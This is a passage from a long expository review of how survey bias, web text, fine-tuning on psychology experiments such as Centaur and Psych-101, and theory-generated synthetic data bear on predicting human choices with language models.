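| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with contact details on file | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points |
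| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel, recruited through a random sample of postal addresses | Age, gender, race, education, region, city or country, income and, in some waves, party | 4.2 points |

The CDC's count also has errors. In *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a summary of the study, Bradley allows for a 5% error in the count, which puts the Facebook survey's error between 14 and 20 points and the Census survey's between 11 and 17. The Axios-Ipsos intervals contained the CDC's figure in ten of eleven waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the true figure.

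The identity shows how small a correlation can cause a 17-point error. With 250,000 responses from 255 million adults, √((N − n)/n) is about 32. Taking σ as 0.5,

ρ = 0.17/(32 × 0.5) ≈ 0.011

and the effective sample size is 0.25/0.17², or about 9. Bradley and colleagues likewise calculated that the survey was worth fewer than ten random respondents in April 2021.

A correlation of 0.011 looks negligible only because almost nobody responds to the survey in a given week. Suppose half of all adults had been vaccinated and 67% of respondents had. Then about 0.13% of vaccinated people responded, compared with 0.065% of unvaccinated people, so vaccinated people were twice as likely to respond. If that ratio stayed the same, inviting ten times as many people would still give an estimate of 67%. In the identity, ρ would rise to 0.034 and cancel the benefit of the extra responses.

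### Why weighting did not repair the large surveys

Survey researchers try to correct this kind of imbalance with weights, which count some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake from Two Large Surveys* (2023) describes the weights used in the Facebook survey. One set used age and gender to adjust for Facebook users who ignored the invitation. Another matched the adjusted sample to the adult population by age and sex within each state.

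The Facebook survey's weights did not account for education. People with no more than a high-school education make up 39% of American adults but were only 21% of the survey's weighted sample. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. The Census survey reported vaccination rates from 39% among people with a high-school education to 67% among those with postgraduate degrees. Applying those rates to the Facebook survey's mix of education levels raises the national estimate by only about three points, so education explains some of the survey's 11-point error but not most of it.

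The Census survey is stronger evidence that weighting has limits. Its weights matched the population on education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May. Weighting works only if the people who respond resemble those of the same age, sex, education and so on who don't. They won't if, for example, people who trust the government are more likely both to get vaccinated and to answer a Census Bureau survey. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and living in the countryside contributed to the error. Neither large survey recorded respondents' party, and the Census Bureau isn't allowed to ask about it.

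Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey had been weighted. Its error rose from one point to two, while the Facebook survey was off by 11 points at the time. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos contacts people by post and lends tablets to those without internet access. Only 21 of these "offline" panellists took part in that wave, but dropping them raised the estimate by half a point.

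Meng explains that weights rarely solve the problem completely. They can bring ρ closer to zero, but matching a random sample requires a ρ of about 1/√N, which is 0.00006 for American adults. Getting that close requires knowing each person's chance of responding almost exactly. Uneven weights also add noise, because a few people's answers count for a lot.

Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

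### What a skewed survey can still measure

The Facebook survey also ran in India, and *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison there. The Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses a week and overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. A telephone survey with a median of 2,700 responses overestimated it by 14 points. Their median effective sample sizes were 2 and 9 respectively, so even the telephone survey, which used random sampling, lost nearly all the benefit of its size.

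In India's Facebook sample, 84% of respondents were men before weighting. Weighting on gender only reduced this to 66%, compared with 52% of the adult population. Yang and colleagues think the gap remained partly because people in India often share phones and accounts, or give the wrong gender on their profiles. About 74% of the weighted sample had a college education, compared with 13% of the population.

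The same survey did much better on other questions. Yang and colleagues tested how well it measured the change in vaccination from one week to the next:

| What the Facebook survey estimated | Median effective sample size, United States | Median effective sample size, India |
|---|---|---|
| Share vaccinated | 15 | 2 |
| Change since the previous week | 10,113 | 1,922 |

Subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes any skew the two share. Shared skew also cancelled in the survey's estimate of the gap between men and women in the United States, which had an effective sample size of 1,999. The survey estimated the gap at 5 points, and the CDC estimated it at 7.

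The figure for weekly changes makes the survey look slightly more accurate than it was. The median error in the United States was only 0.7 percentage points, but vaccination was rising by three to four points a week, so the survey overstated a typical week's increase by about a fifth. These errors were in the same direction and added up to nine or ten points over the spring, which is why Bradley and colleagues could object that the survey also got the trend wrong.

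Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied in *Big data, big problems* for the team that ran the survey in the United States. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to catch local outbreaks early, which takes many responses every day from each large city or county. They never expected it to show how many people had COVID-19, since a cough can have many causes. A sudden rise in reported coughs would still be a useful warning, even if the estimated level was wrong.

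Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their Facebook survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. An official deciding which states needed more help would have been better off with the survey than with 1,000 random respondents, an average of only twenty per state. Bradley and colleagues found a similar improvement. The rank correlation between the survey and the CDC data rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

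The reply also disputes that a rising ρ means the data are getting worse. Suppose one of two equal-sized groups is twice as likely to be vaccinated and four times as likely to respond. When 20% of that group and 10% of the other are vaccinated, the true share is 15% but the survey estimate is 18%. When the rates reach 80% and 40%, the true share is 60% but the estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 3 points to 12, although nobody's likelihood of responding has changed.

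This example supports the survey's quality but weakens the case for using the survey to measure trends. The survey team had advised analysts to focus on changes over time because the errors would probably stay constant over short periods. In the example, response behaviour never changes, yet the survey still exaggerates the rise by a fifth, much as the real one did. Analysts could rely on such a survey to tell whether vaccination was speeding up or one state was ahead of another, but they would need some correction to estimate by how much.

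Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that people don't always tell the truth. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Someone embarrassed to be unvaccinated could say yes to that question without lying. If wording explains part of the difference, then ρ reflects both who responded and what they were willing to admit. Bradley and colleagues accept this, but point out that the effective sample size still holds, because it depends only on the total error. Asking more people the same question wouldn't remove this kind of error either.

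### How far this applies to language models

A language model's predictions depend on the prompt and aren't simply an average of its training text, so having too much text from one kind of person need not skew them. In the earlier example, 90% of people with overdue rent take the $50, and 50% of poker players do. If the two groups are equally common but poker players write 80% of the posts, a model with no information about the person would predict 58% instead of 70%. If the prompt mentions that the person owes rent, the model could still predict 90%, provided its training data included enough posts by such people. More text helps because it includes more examples from groups that rarely post.

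This works, and can fail, for the same reason as survey weighting. The prompt has to identify the group, and the people in it who write have to resemble those who don't. If 60% of all poker players would take the $50 but only 50% of those who post about such choices would, the model will learn 50%, and nothing in the text would reveal the mistake.

Meng's identity is exact for surveys but only an analogy for language models. Web text has no list of N people from which n responded. One person may write ten thousand posts while another appears only in someone else's posts, and most posts don't record a choice. Nobody can calculate ρ for a body of web text, so any effective sample size given for it would be made up. Meng also covers only averages, and sets aside predictions about individuals as a harder problem.

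The identity does apply directly to a model's average score on a test. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) uses it for image classifiers, whose accuracy is an average over every image they might be shown. If the correlation between an image being in the test and the classifier getting it right were 0.1, testing on half of all possible images would estimate that accuracy no better than testing on 100 random ones. The same reasoning applies to models of human choice. A score on a large collection of published experiments is an average over the situations researchers chose to study and share, so adding more such experiments may not bring it closer to the average over everyday decisions.

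The formula with skew² and σ²/n also applies when a model stands in for survey respondents and answers the same question many times. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of people would say yes, but 60% of the model's simulated respondents do. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval around the estimate is too wide to be useful, and from about eighteen onwards it is too narrow to include the true 40%. Huang and colleagues therefore take older questions with known human answers and find the largest number of simulated answers for which the intervals still usually contain the human average. They use this number to estimate how many real respondents the model is equivalent to.

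In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure a model's worth more simply, by dividing the average variance of one person's answer by the model's mean squared error, the same calculation that gave 9 for the Facebook survey. Sixteen models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer to 961 questions from older surveys. The weakest was worth 6 respondents and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models were trained, the range was 7 to 49.

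These are averages. On three out of four questions, the best model was more accurate than a survey of 23 people, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. The model is quite good for a quick first guess, but a user can't tell which answers are bad.

Combining models hardly helped. On the older surveys, the sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, when they would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Bang and colleagues think the models have learned from largely the same public record. The shared errors are consistent with skewed web text, but similar post-training or the same missing information could also produce them.

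When two predictions by the same model share an error, subtracting one from the other can remove much of it. For example, a model that overestimates support for a policy among young people will often overestimate it among everyone. Bang and colleagues took the real overall result of a poll and added the gap that Claude Fable 5.2 predicted between a group and the whole population. The subtraction removed much of the skew, as it did for the weekly changes in vaccination. The resulting estimate was as accurate as a survey of 116 people from that group, compared with 27 for the model's direct answer.

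Subtracting one prediction from another does not always remove skew, because it removes only the error that both predictions share. A model that misjudges how people react to a message gets only one side of the comparison wrong. In Li and Ji's climate experiment, the models did relatively worse on the effects of messages, which are differences of this kind, than on individual answers.

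## The case for curated records of human behaviour

Supporters of curated data accept that a model learns language and a lot about the world from web text, but they argue that accurate prediction also needs records of what people did in known conditions. Someone who writes online about turning down a gamble seldom gives the exact odds, and people who found the choice too dull to mention leave no record. An experimenter, by contrast, records the odds, the instructions and every choice.

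The best-known test of this idea is Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of experiments. Llama 3.1 70B is a web-trained model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Turning experiments into training text

Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues picked studies that had published data on every individual choice and that could be put into words without losing much, then transcribed them by hand. In one experiment, lottery N offers an 80% chance of 4 points and lottery U pays 3 points for certain. The transcript contains the instructions, the two lotteries and the participant's choice of U, followed by the next pair. In other experiments, people play slot machines,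 remember letters or guess the weather from tarot cards.

Most of the text in a transcript is instructions and descriptions, and a model trained in the ordinary way would mainly learn to predict those. Binz and colleagues therefore counted only the errors on human responses. The model still reads the rest of the transcript, but its errors in predicting that text don't affect training.

They also left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added small "adapters" to its layers. Where a layer used to calculate XW from its input X, it now calculates

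Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

W is the original weight matrix, which stays frozen. L₁ and L₂ are two thin matrices that fine-tuning adjusts, and α scales their effect. Their width is called the rank, and a higher rank lets fine-tuning change the model in more ways. Centaur's adapters have a rank of 8 and add 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

### How well Centaur predicts

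Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of them formulas that psychologists had developed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for lotteries. They then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101. These are the negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better:

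| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law-school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Llama's score of 0.58 means that it typically gave a probability of 56% to what the person did. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to 64%. Centaur also beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments for which Binz and colleagues had one.

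The comparison on three slot machines overstates Centaur's advantage, because the cognitive model had to use settings fitted to a game with two machines. It scored 0.98, where lower is better and random guessing would score 1.10. Llama is a better baseline for unfamiliar tasks. Centaur clearly beat Llama in five of six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, and the difference in the sixth could easily be due to chance.

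The improvement seems to come from the behavioural data rather than from extra training in general. Binz and colleagues tested three other versions of Llama, which developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions, role-playing and reasoning, and none predicted people's behaviour better than the original model.

In their later study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments from the larger Psych-201 that were not in its training data. Fine-tuning improved its predictions by an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The true average could plausibly range from about 0.1 to 0.5, but the estimate is more than twice the 0.11 that models lost when developers turned them into chat assistants.

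### Fine-tuning or a bigger model?

Centaur combines a large model with a large behavioural dataset, and its scores do not show which of the two matters more. Oh and Gobet separated their effects by fine-tuning fourteen base models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and varying the adapter rank and the amount of training data. Their main comparisons use five Qwen3 and three Llama 3 models, because several of the others can process only part of a long transcript.

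Fine-tuning improved predictions for new participants in familiar experiments about ten times as much as increasing model size did. It lowered the eight models' scores (lower is better) by 0.188 on average. Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lowered its score from 0.731 to 0.528, and moving up to the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model lowered the score by only another 0.019. The typical probability given to the person's choice rose from 48% to 59% with fine-tuning, and then to 60% with the model 23 times larger.

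With adapters of rank 32 or more, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the score of 0.524 from Gobet's own 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. The reproduction used adapters of rank 8, however, and at that rank a model needed about three billion parameters to match it. The result shows that Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments doesn't require a huge model, though a 70-billion-parameter model with larger adapters might do better.

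Size matters much more on unfamiliar experiments. Oh and Gobet tested the models on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 and estimated how much a tenfold increase in size improved the score:

| Models | Familiar experiments | Unseen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

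After fine-tuning, larger models had almost no advantage over smaller ones on the experiments included in fine-tuning, but they kept most of their advantage on other experiments. The eight fine-tuned models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on the included experiments and between 0.788 and 1.033 on the unseen ones.

Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B, the best untuned model, on the unseen experiments. This count understates the benefit of fine-tuning, because nearly all of the other eleven were smaller than Qwen3-14B, often by a factor of ten or more. The best of the eight main models beat Qwen3-14B by 0.081 on unseen experiments and by 0.138 on familiar ones, so more than half of the top-end advantage carried over. A small fine-tuned model is still a poor substitute for a large untuned one when the task is new.

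Adding more participants seems to improve transfer only slightly. Oh and Gobet trained on a sixteenth of Psych-101 and then doubled the data four times, always keeping all 160 experiments. The gains for the 14-billion-parameter model were 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. They did not test adding experiments, though they expect that to matter more. A laboratory with money for 10,000 more participants would probably do better to spread them over a hundred new tasks than to assign them all to a familiar one.

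### What web text and behavioural records each contribute

The pattern suggests that models learn different things from behavioural records and web text. A model learns from behavioural records how often people choose a guaranteed payoff, how quickly they give up on a losing slot machine and how erratic their choices are. Even a small model trained on thousands of players can predict the next player's choices in the same game. In a new game, the model has to infer from the description what is at stake and which earlier behaviour is relevant, and it relies on what it learned from web text to do this.

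The two sources also overlap. Fine-tuning on experiments improved the smallest Qwen3 model by 0.203 but the largest by only 0.138, because the largest already predicted people better beforehand. Larger base models also predicted people better in Ziems and colleagues' tests.

Still, this is indirect evidence about web text, because a larger model may be better at using the information in a prompt, whatever text it trained on. Training a model from scratch on Psych-101 alone would show how much pretraining contributes, and Binz and colleagues suggest a similar experiment as future work. The dataset has about 254 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what current language models train on.

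For a well-known experiment, a description of the task can give a model much of what it would otherwise learn from behavioural records. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, used the "two-step task", in which a participant chooses a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. They let other language models look up how the task works, without training them on the task. Some of these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. But psychologists have written about the two-step task for years, and the same approach might not work for an experiment that nobody has described.

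### Does Centaur just continue a pattern?

Someone who has chosen certain money over a gamble in nine of the last ten choices will probably do so again. A model can use this pattern without knowing what the gambles are. In the coin-toss example, a model improved its predictions by working out which group a person belonged to, and counting that person's previous choices would have much the same effect.

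Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when they removed the task from the prompt. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models once they removed the participant's earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it fits people best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose J every time, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the keys the person had pressed, it still beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

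The false instructions are weak evidence for that, because the transcript goes on to show the participant pressing keys other than J, so anyone predicting that participant's choices should ignore the instructions too. Deleting the instructions isn't decisive either, because the rest of the transcript still describes each choice and its result. In a task about planting trees, for instance, it gives each tree's leafiness and the points the participant won or missed. The test with only key presses is much stronger evidence, because two of the cognitive models predicted less accurately than a model that was given no description of the task.

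But Centaur always predicted best with the complete transcript, so it was using more than the sequence of keys. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* said that four tasks "shift the burden of proof" but do not refute the broader programme.

Binz and colleagues had themselves found signs of the same dependence. In two experiments, on risky choices and on choices between money now and money later, they had Centaur predict each response without the participant's other responses. Its performance fell to about that of the cognitive models, roughly half of the estimated noise ceiling. With the earlier choices included, it scored well above the ceiling, which is possible only because the ceiling was calculated as if those choices contained no information.

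The comparison with cognitive models was also lopsided because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the participants in an experiment. Prospect theory's predictions were therefore based on the same attitude to risk for everyone, while Centaur's could reflect how cautious each participant had been so far.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what someone wants to predict. A shop that wants to know what a regular customer will buy next should use the customer's past purchases, but a ministry that wants to know how many people would join a new pension scheme has no past choices about that scheme. The relevant score for the ministry is the one without history, and in the two experiments where Binz and colleagues measured it, a model trained on 10 million choices did no better than a formula.

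### Hiding what participants saw

Oh and Gobet tested the objection more widely, using eight fine-tuned models and 27 experiments. They removed information in three steps. First, they deleted the instructions. Next, they replaced the details of each trial with placeholders, so that "a big black square" became "a shape" and a number of points became "some points", but kept a minimal statement of which keys were available. Last, they deleted the descriptions altogether and left only the earlier choices.

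They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each step:

share kept = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full transcript)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing at random. With two options, random guessing scores 0.69. A model that scores 0.49 with the full transcript and 0.54 without the instructions has kept 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of its improvement over random guessing.

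| What the model could read | Average share kept |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Earlier choices, with placeholders for what the person saw and was told | −12% |
| Earlier choices only | −26% |

Replacing the content with placeholders caused 75.7% of the total fall. It took the models from 84% to −12%, which is worse than random guessing. If they had mainly been continuing a pattern of key presses or recognising the transcript's layout, they should have kept most of their accuracy.

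The results are consistent with Xie and Zhu's on the tasks the two studies share. Earlier choices alone were still enough to predict well in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but those tasks were unusual among the 27 experiments.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and each trial is independent of the last. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In another, the sums on offer depend on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions. The predictions therefore depended on order mainly in the experiment where order was informative, although this is only one experiment of each kind.

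The scores below zero show a weakness in the masking test. A model with no useful information can score zero by giving each option the same probability. To score lower, it has to be confident and wrong, probably because it had never seen transcripts full of placeholders. Some of the fall may therefore come from the unfamiliar text and not from the missing information. A cleaner test would fine-tune another model on the masked transcripts and measure how well it learns to predict from them.

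The placeholders also hid the stimuli and the feedback together, so the test can't show which of them the models used. Without any instructions, the models still kept 84% of what they had learned. Relying so little on instructions may be harmless when the trials make the task obvious, but it would matter to a researcher predicting how people respond to different instructions, as with the disease problem, where the wording reversed the majority's choice.

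*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support for Centaur. The study tested Centaur on nine experiments in which people read computer code and, for example, worked out what it would print or rated how readable it was. Centaur matched the human answers better than Llama did. It also relied significantly less than Llama on earlier trials and responses, and gained more from information about the task. If fine-tuning had mainly taught Centaur to copy patterns from earlier answers, it should have relied on them more than Llama did.

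### Simulating a whole session

In all these tests, the model predicts a person's next choice given what that person actually did up to that point. A researcher who wants to try out an experiment before running it with people needs the model to make every choice in the session in place of a participant. This is harder, because one unusual choice affects the rest of the session.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the "horizon task", a slot-machine game that measures how much people explore. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. They also reported that in the two-step task, its simulated players varied in strategy much as human players do.

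*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion from a similar slot-machine game. People explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted real participants' choices about as well as a specialised model, but it struggled to reproduce this pattern when it made its own choices. In another game, the better option changed without warning, and in some simulated sessions Centaur never adapted. A model can evidently earn an average reward similar to people's without showing the behaviour that the task was designed to measure.

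Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that nobody has tested Centaur severely enough to know whether it reproduces the effects psychologists care about. They also point out that it lacks the basic limits of a human mind, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

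Their last objection is that successful prediction doesn't explain anything. This is true, but it matters less to someone who only wants a forecast, and good predictions can help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. Another AI model generated a rule for how people decided. The rule fitted worse than Centaur, so they looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. People had sometimes followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more good ratings. After the researchers adjusted the rule to allow for this, it fitted as well as Centaur, and a person could understand it.

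### Surveys and social-science experiments

Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making in the laboratory, and its participants come disproportionately from rich Western countries. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on surveys and on experiments with broader samples:

| Dataset or model | Human records used for fine-tuning | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people | One person's next choice |
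| SubPOP | About 70,000 group results from opinion surveys | How a group's answers divide |
| Socrates | 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments | Individual responses and their spread in each version of an experiment |
| Be.FM | 883,350 personality answers from 17,667 people and 82,057 records from 68,790 players of six economic games | Several kinds of behaviour |

SubPOP comes from Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained base models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question, the model read a description of one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South, and learned to match the whole split of that group's answers. Suh and colleagues then tested the models on Pew questions about topics left out of the training, and on 133 questions from the General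 Social Survey, which another institution runs. The scores are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better:

| Prediction | New topics | Another institution's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, not fine-tuned | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
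| A fresh sample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model barely did better than giving every answer the same probability. Afterwards, it beat an untuned model ten times its size. Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the distance between predicted and human answers on new topics by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternative method, but the average distances they report for their four models give a reduction of 32% to 40%. Even the best model was about three times as far from the human answers as a fresh sample of respondents would be.

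The results are similar to Oh and Gobet's. After fine-tuning, the larger model's advantage was 0.012 on questions from the familiar survey and 0.025 on those from the unfamiliar one. Extra data of the same kind also had diminishing returns, since a quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring one of their models down to 0.07, but this extrapolates far beyond the amounts they tested.

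Fine-tuning also taught the models to use descriptions of people. When Suh and colleagues told Llama 2 7B how educated a group was, its predictions followed the differences between real groups only after fine-tuning. This held even for education levels missing from the training data. Fine-tuning closed 43% to 45% of the gap to the human benchmark for groups that were not in the training data, compared with 47% for groups that were. Suh and colleagues think this works because surveys link each answer to a group, which web text rarely does. That could help explain why adding age or nationality to a prompt helped ordinary language models so little in Psych-201, though predicting a group's opinions is easier than predicting one person's choices.

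*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents Socrates, a model that predicts a participant's answer in an experiment from details such as age, sex and politics, and from the version of the experiment that the person saw. The data come from 210 studies by an American programme that runs experiments on nationally representative samples. An AI agent converted the files into a standard format.

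On studies absent from its training data, the larger Socrates model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than its base model's, and 13% closer than those of GPT-4o, a much larger but now old assistant. The improvement was 71% when the training data included other versions of the same experiment. Training on just a tenth of an experiment's data reduced the error for its remaining participants by 13%. This suggests that a researcher could run part of a study on people and use such a model to estimate the rest.

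The records of human behaviour probably account for only part of the 26% gain. Kolluri and colleagues started from chat assistants, so some of the gain may come from undoing the effects of post-training. SubPOP doesn't have this problem because Suh and colleagues started from base models.

The score also measures how closely the predicted answers match the real ones within each version of an experiment, not how well the model predicts the difference between versions. As Li and Ji's climate experiment showed, better predictions of answers don't guarantee better forecasts of which message will change people's minds.

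Kolluri and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on people's answers gave the most accurate predicted distributions of answers. Predictions for individuals were most accurate when the model was trained on contrasting pairs, learning to prefer a person's real answer to someone else's.

Be.FM (2025) mixes personality questionnaires and economic games with the titles and abstracts of 2,703 papers in behavioural science. The papers contain findings about people instead of records of individual behaviour, so Be.FM partly tests whether a model can learn from researchers' conclusions as well as from raw choices. HumanLLM (2026) takes its data from the internet. Oh and Gobet say it extends Centaur's approach to social media, with more emphasis on predicting particular individuals. Social-media records cover far more of daily life than laboratory experiments do, and a developer can select the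 most informative ones. However, selection can't supply the choices of people who never post, whereas the surveys behind SubPOP and the experiments behind Socrates sought out a cross-section of the population.

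## The case for synthetic data built from theories of choice

Records of human choices are expensive to collect, and people vary so much that a laboratory needs many answers to each question to get a stable average. Psychologists have usually developed their theories of choice from a few hundred data points or fewer. A neural network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from those few noisy averages, including that people prefer larger prizes to smaller ones.

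Supporters of synthetic data propose first training the network on a theory's predictions of how people would choose between invented gambles. These predictions contain no sampling noise, but they are skewed wherever the theory is wrong about people, and a network trained on a million of them will learn those errors too. The developer therefore fine-tunes the network on real choices afterwards to correct them.

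### Three theories and one coin toss

In the simplest theory, people choose the option with the highest expected value, which is each payoff multiplied by its probability and added up:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The expected value of the coin toss is 0.5 × $120 + 0.5 × $0, or $60, so the theory wrongly predicts that nobody will take the $50.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, keeps the sum but bends both of its parts:

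V = Σ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

v(x) = x^α for gains and −λ|x|^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With α below 1, the second $60 of a prize adds less value than the first. Estimates of α mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.9. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42. If α is 0.8, winning $120 has a value of 46.1, the toss is worth 0.42 × 46.1 = 19.4, and the certain $50 is worth 22.9. Someone with these parameters would take the $50, or any other sure sum above about $41. The parameter λ, usually put at about 2.25, makes losses count for more than gains, which explains why most people refuse a coin toss between winning $100 and losing $100.

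BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017, has no such curves. In this theory, a person combines an estimate of the expected value with a few imagined results, and prefers option A to option B if

[BEV(A) − BEV(B)] + [ST(A) − ST(B)] + e > 0

BEV is the best estimate of the expected value, ST is the average of the imagined results, and e is random error. Some of the imagined results follow the stated odds, while others are biased because people sometimes assume the worst, treat every outcome as equally likely, or notice only whether they would win or lose. BEAST also accounts for people's tendency to pick the option they are less likely to regret immediately.

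Suppose a coin toss pays $120 for heads and nothing for tails, and the alternative is a sure $50. Someone imagines heads, then tails, then the worst case, which is tails again. These imagined results average $40, or $10 less than the sure sum. The toss's expected value is $60, or $10 more than the sure sum, so the two differences cancel and random error determines the choice. Someone who imagines tails every time takes the $50. Because people imagine different results, BEAST predicts the percentage who will choose each option.

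BEAST also predicts choices better than the more famous prospect theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on 48 new choices between gambles with stated odds. BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100 and the better version of prospect theory had 0.0198, so their predictions were typically off by about 10 and 14 percentage points, respectively. But BEAST had the advantage of being fitted to more data, including choices people made after seeing the results of earlier ones.

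### The choice prediction competitions

Those 48 problems come from a competition that Plonsky, Erev and others ran in 2018, after a similar one in 2015. The organisers published people's choices on some problems, and entrants had to predict the percentage of people choosing each option on others. The problems included 14 well-known anomalies, in which people depart from the simple theory, and some gambles with hidden odds. Participants faced each problem 25 times, and after the first five choices they saw what each option had paid.

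Entrants in 2018 had 210 problems to learn from and 60 to predict. Only one of the twenty entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. Plonsky and colleagues express each model's accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. On this measure, the winner, which combined BEAST with machine learning, scored 23.7, the runner-up, a version of BEAST without machine learning, scored 22.7, and the entry without theory scored 15.2. Fourteen entries were statistically indistinguishable from the winner, so the order near the top means little, but the entry without theory was clearly worse.

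### Training a network on BEAST

The winning team fed BEAST's ideas and predictions into its model as extra inputs. The same five researchers then used BEAST to produce training data. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) generated about 100,000 new problems with the procedure behind the 2015 competition, leaving out any that overlapped with the competition's own. They ran BEAST on each problem to get a predicted percentage, and trained a small neural network to reproduce those percentages from the payoffs and odds. They then fine-tuned the network on the human choices from the competition, changing its settings in very small steps to preserve what it had learned from BEAST. They did the same with 85,000 problems for the 2018 competition.

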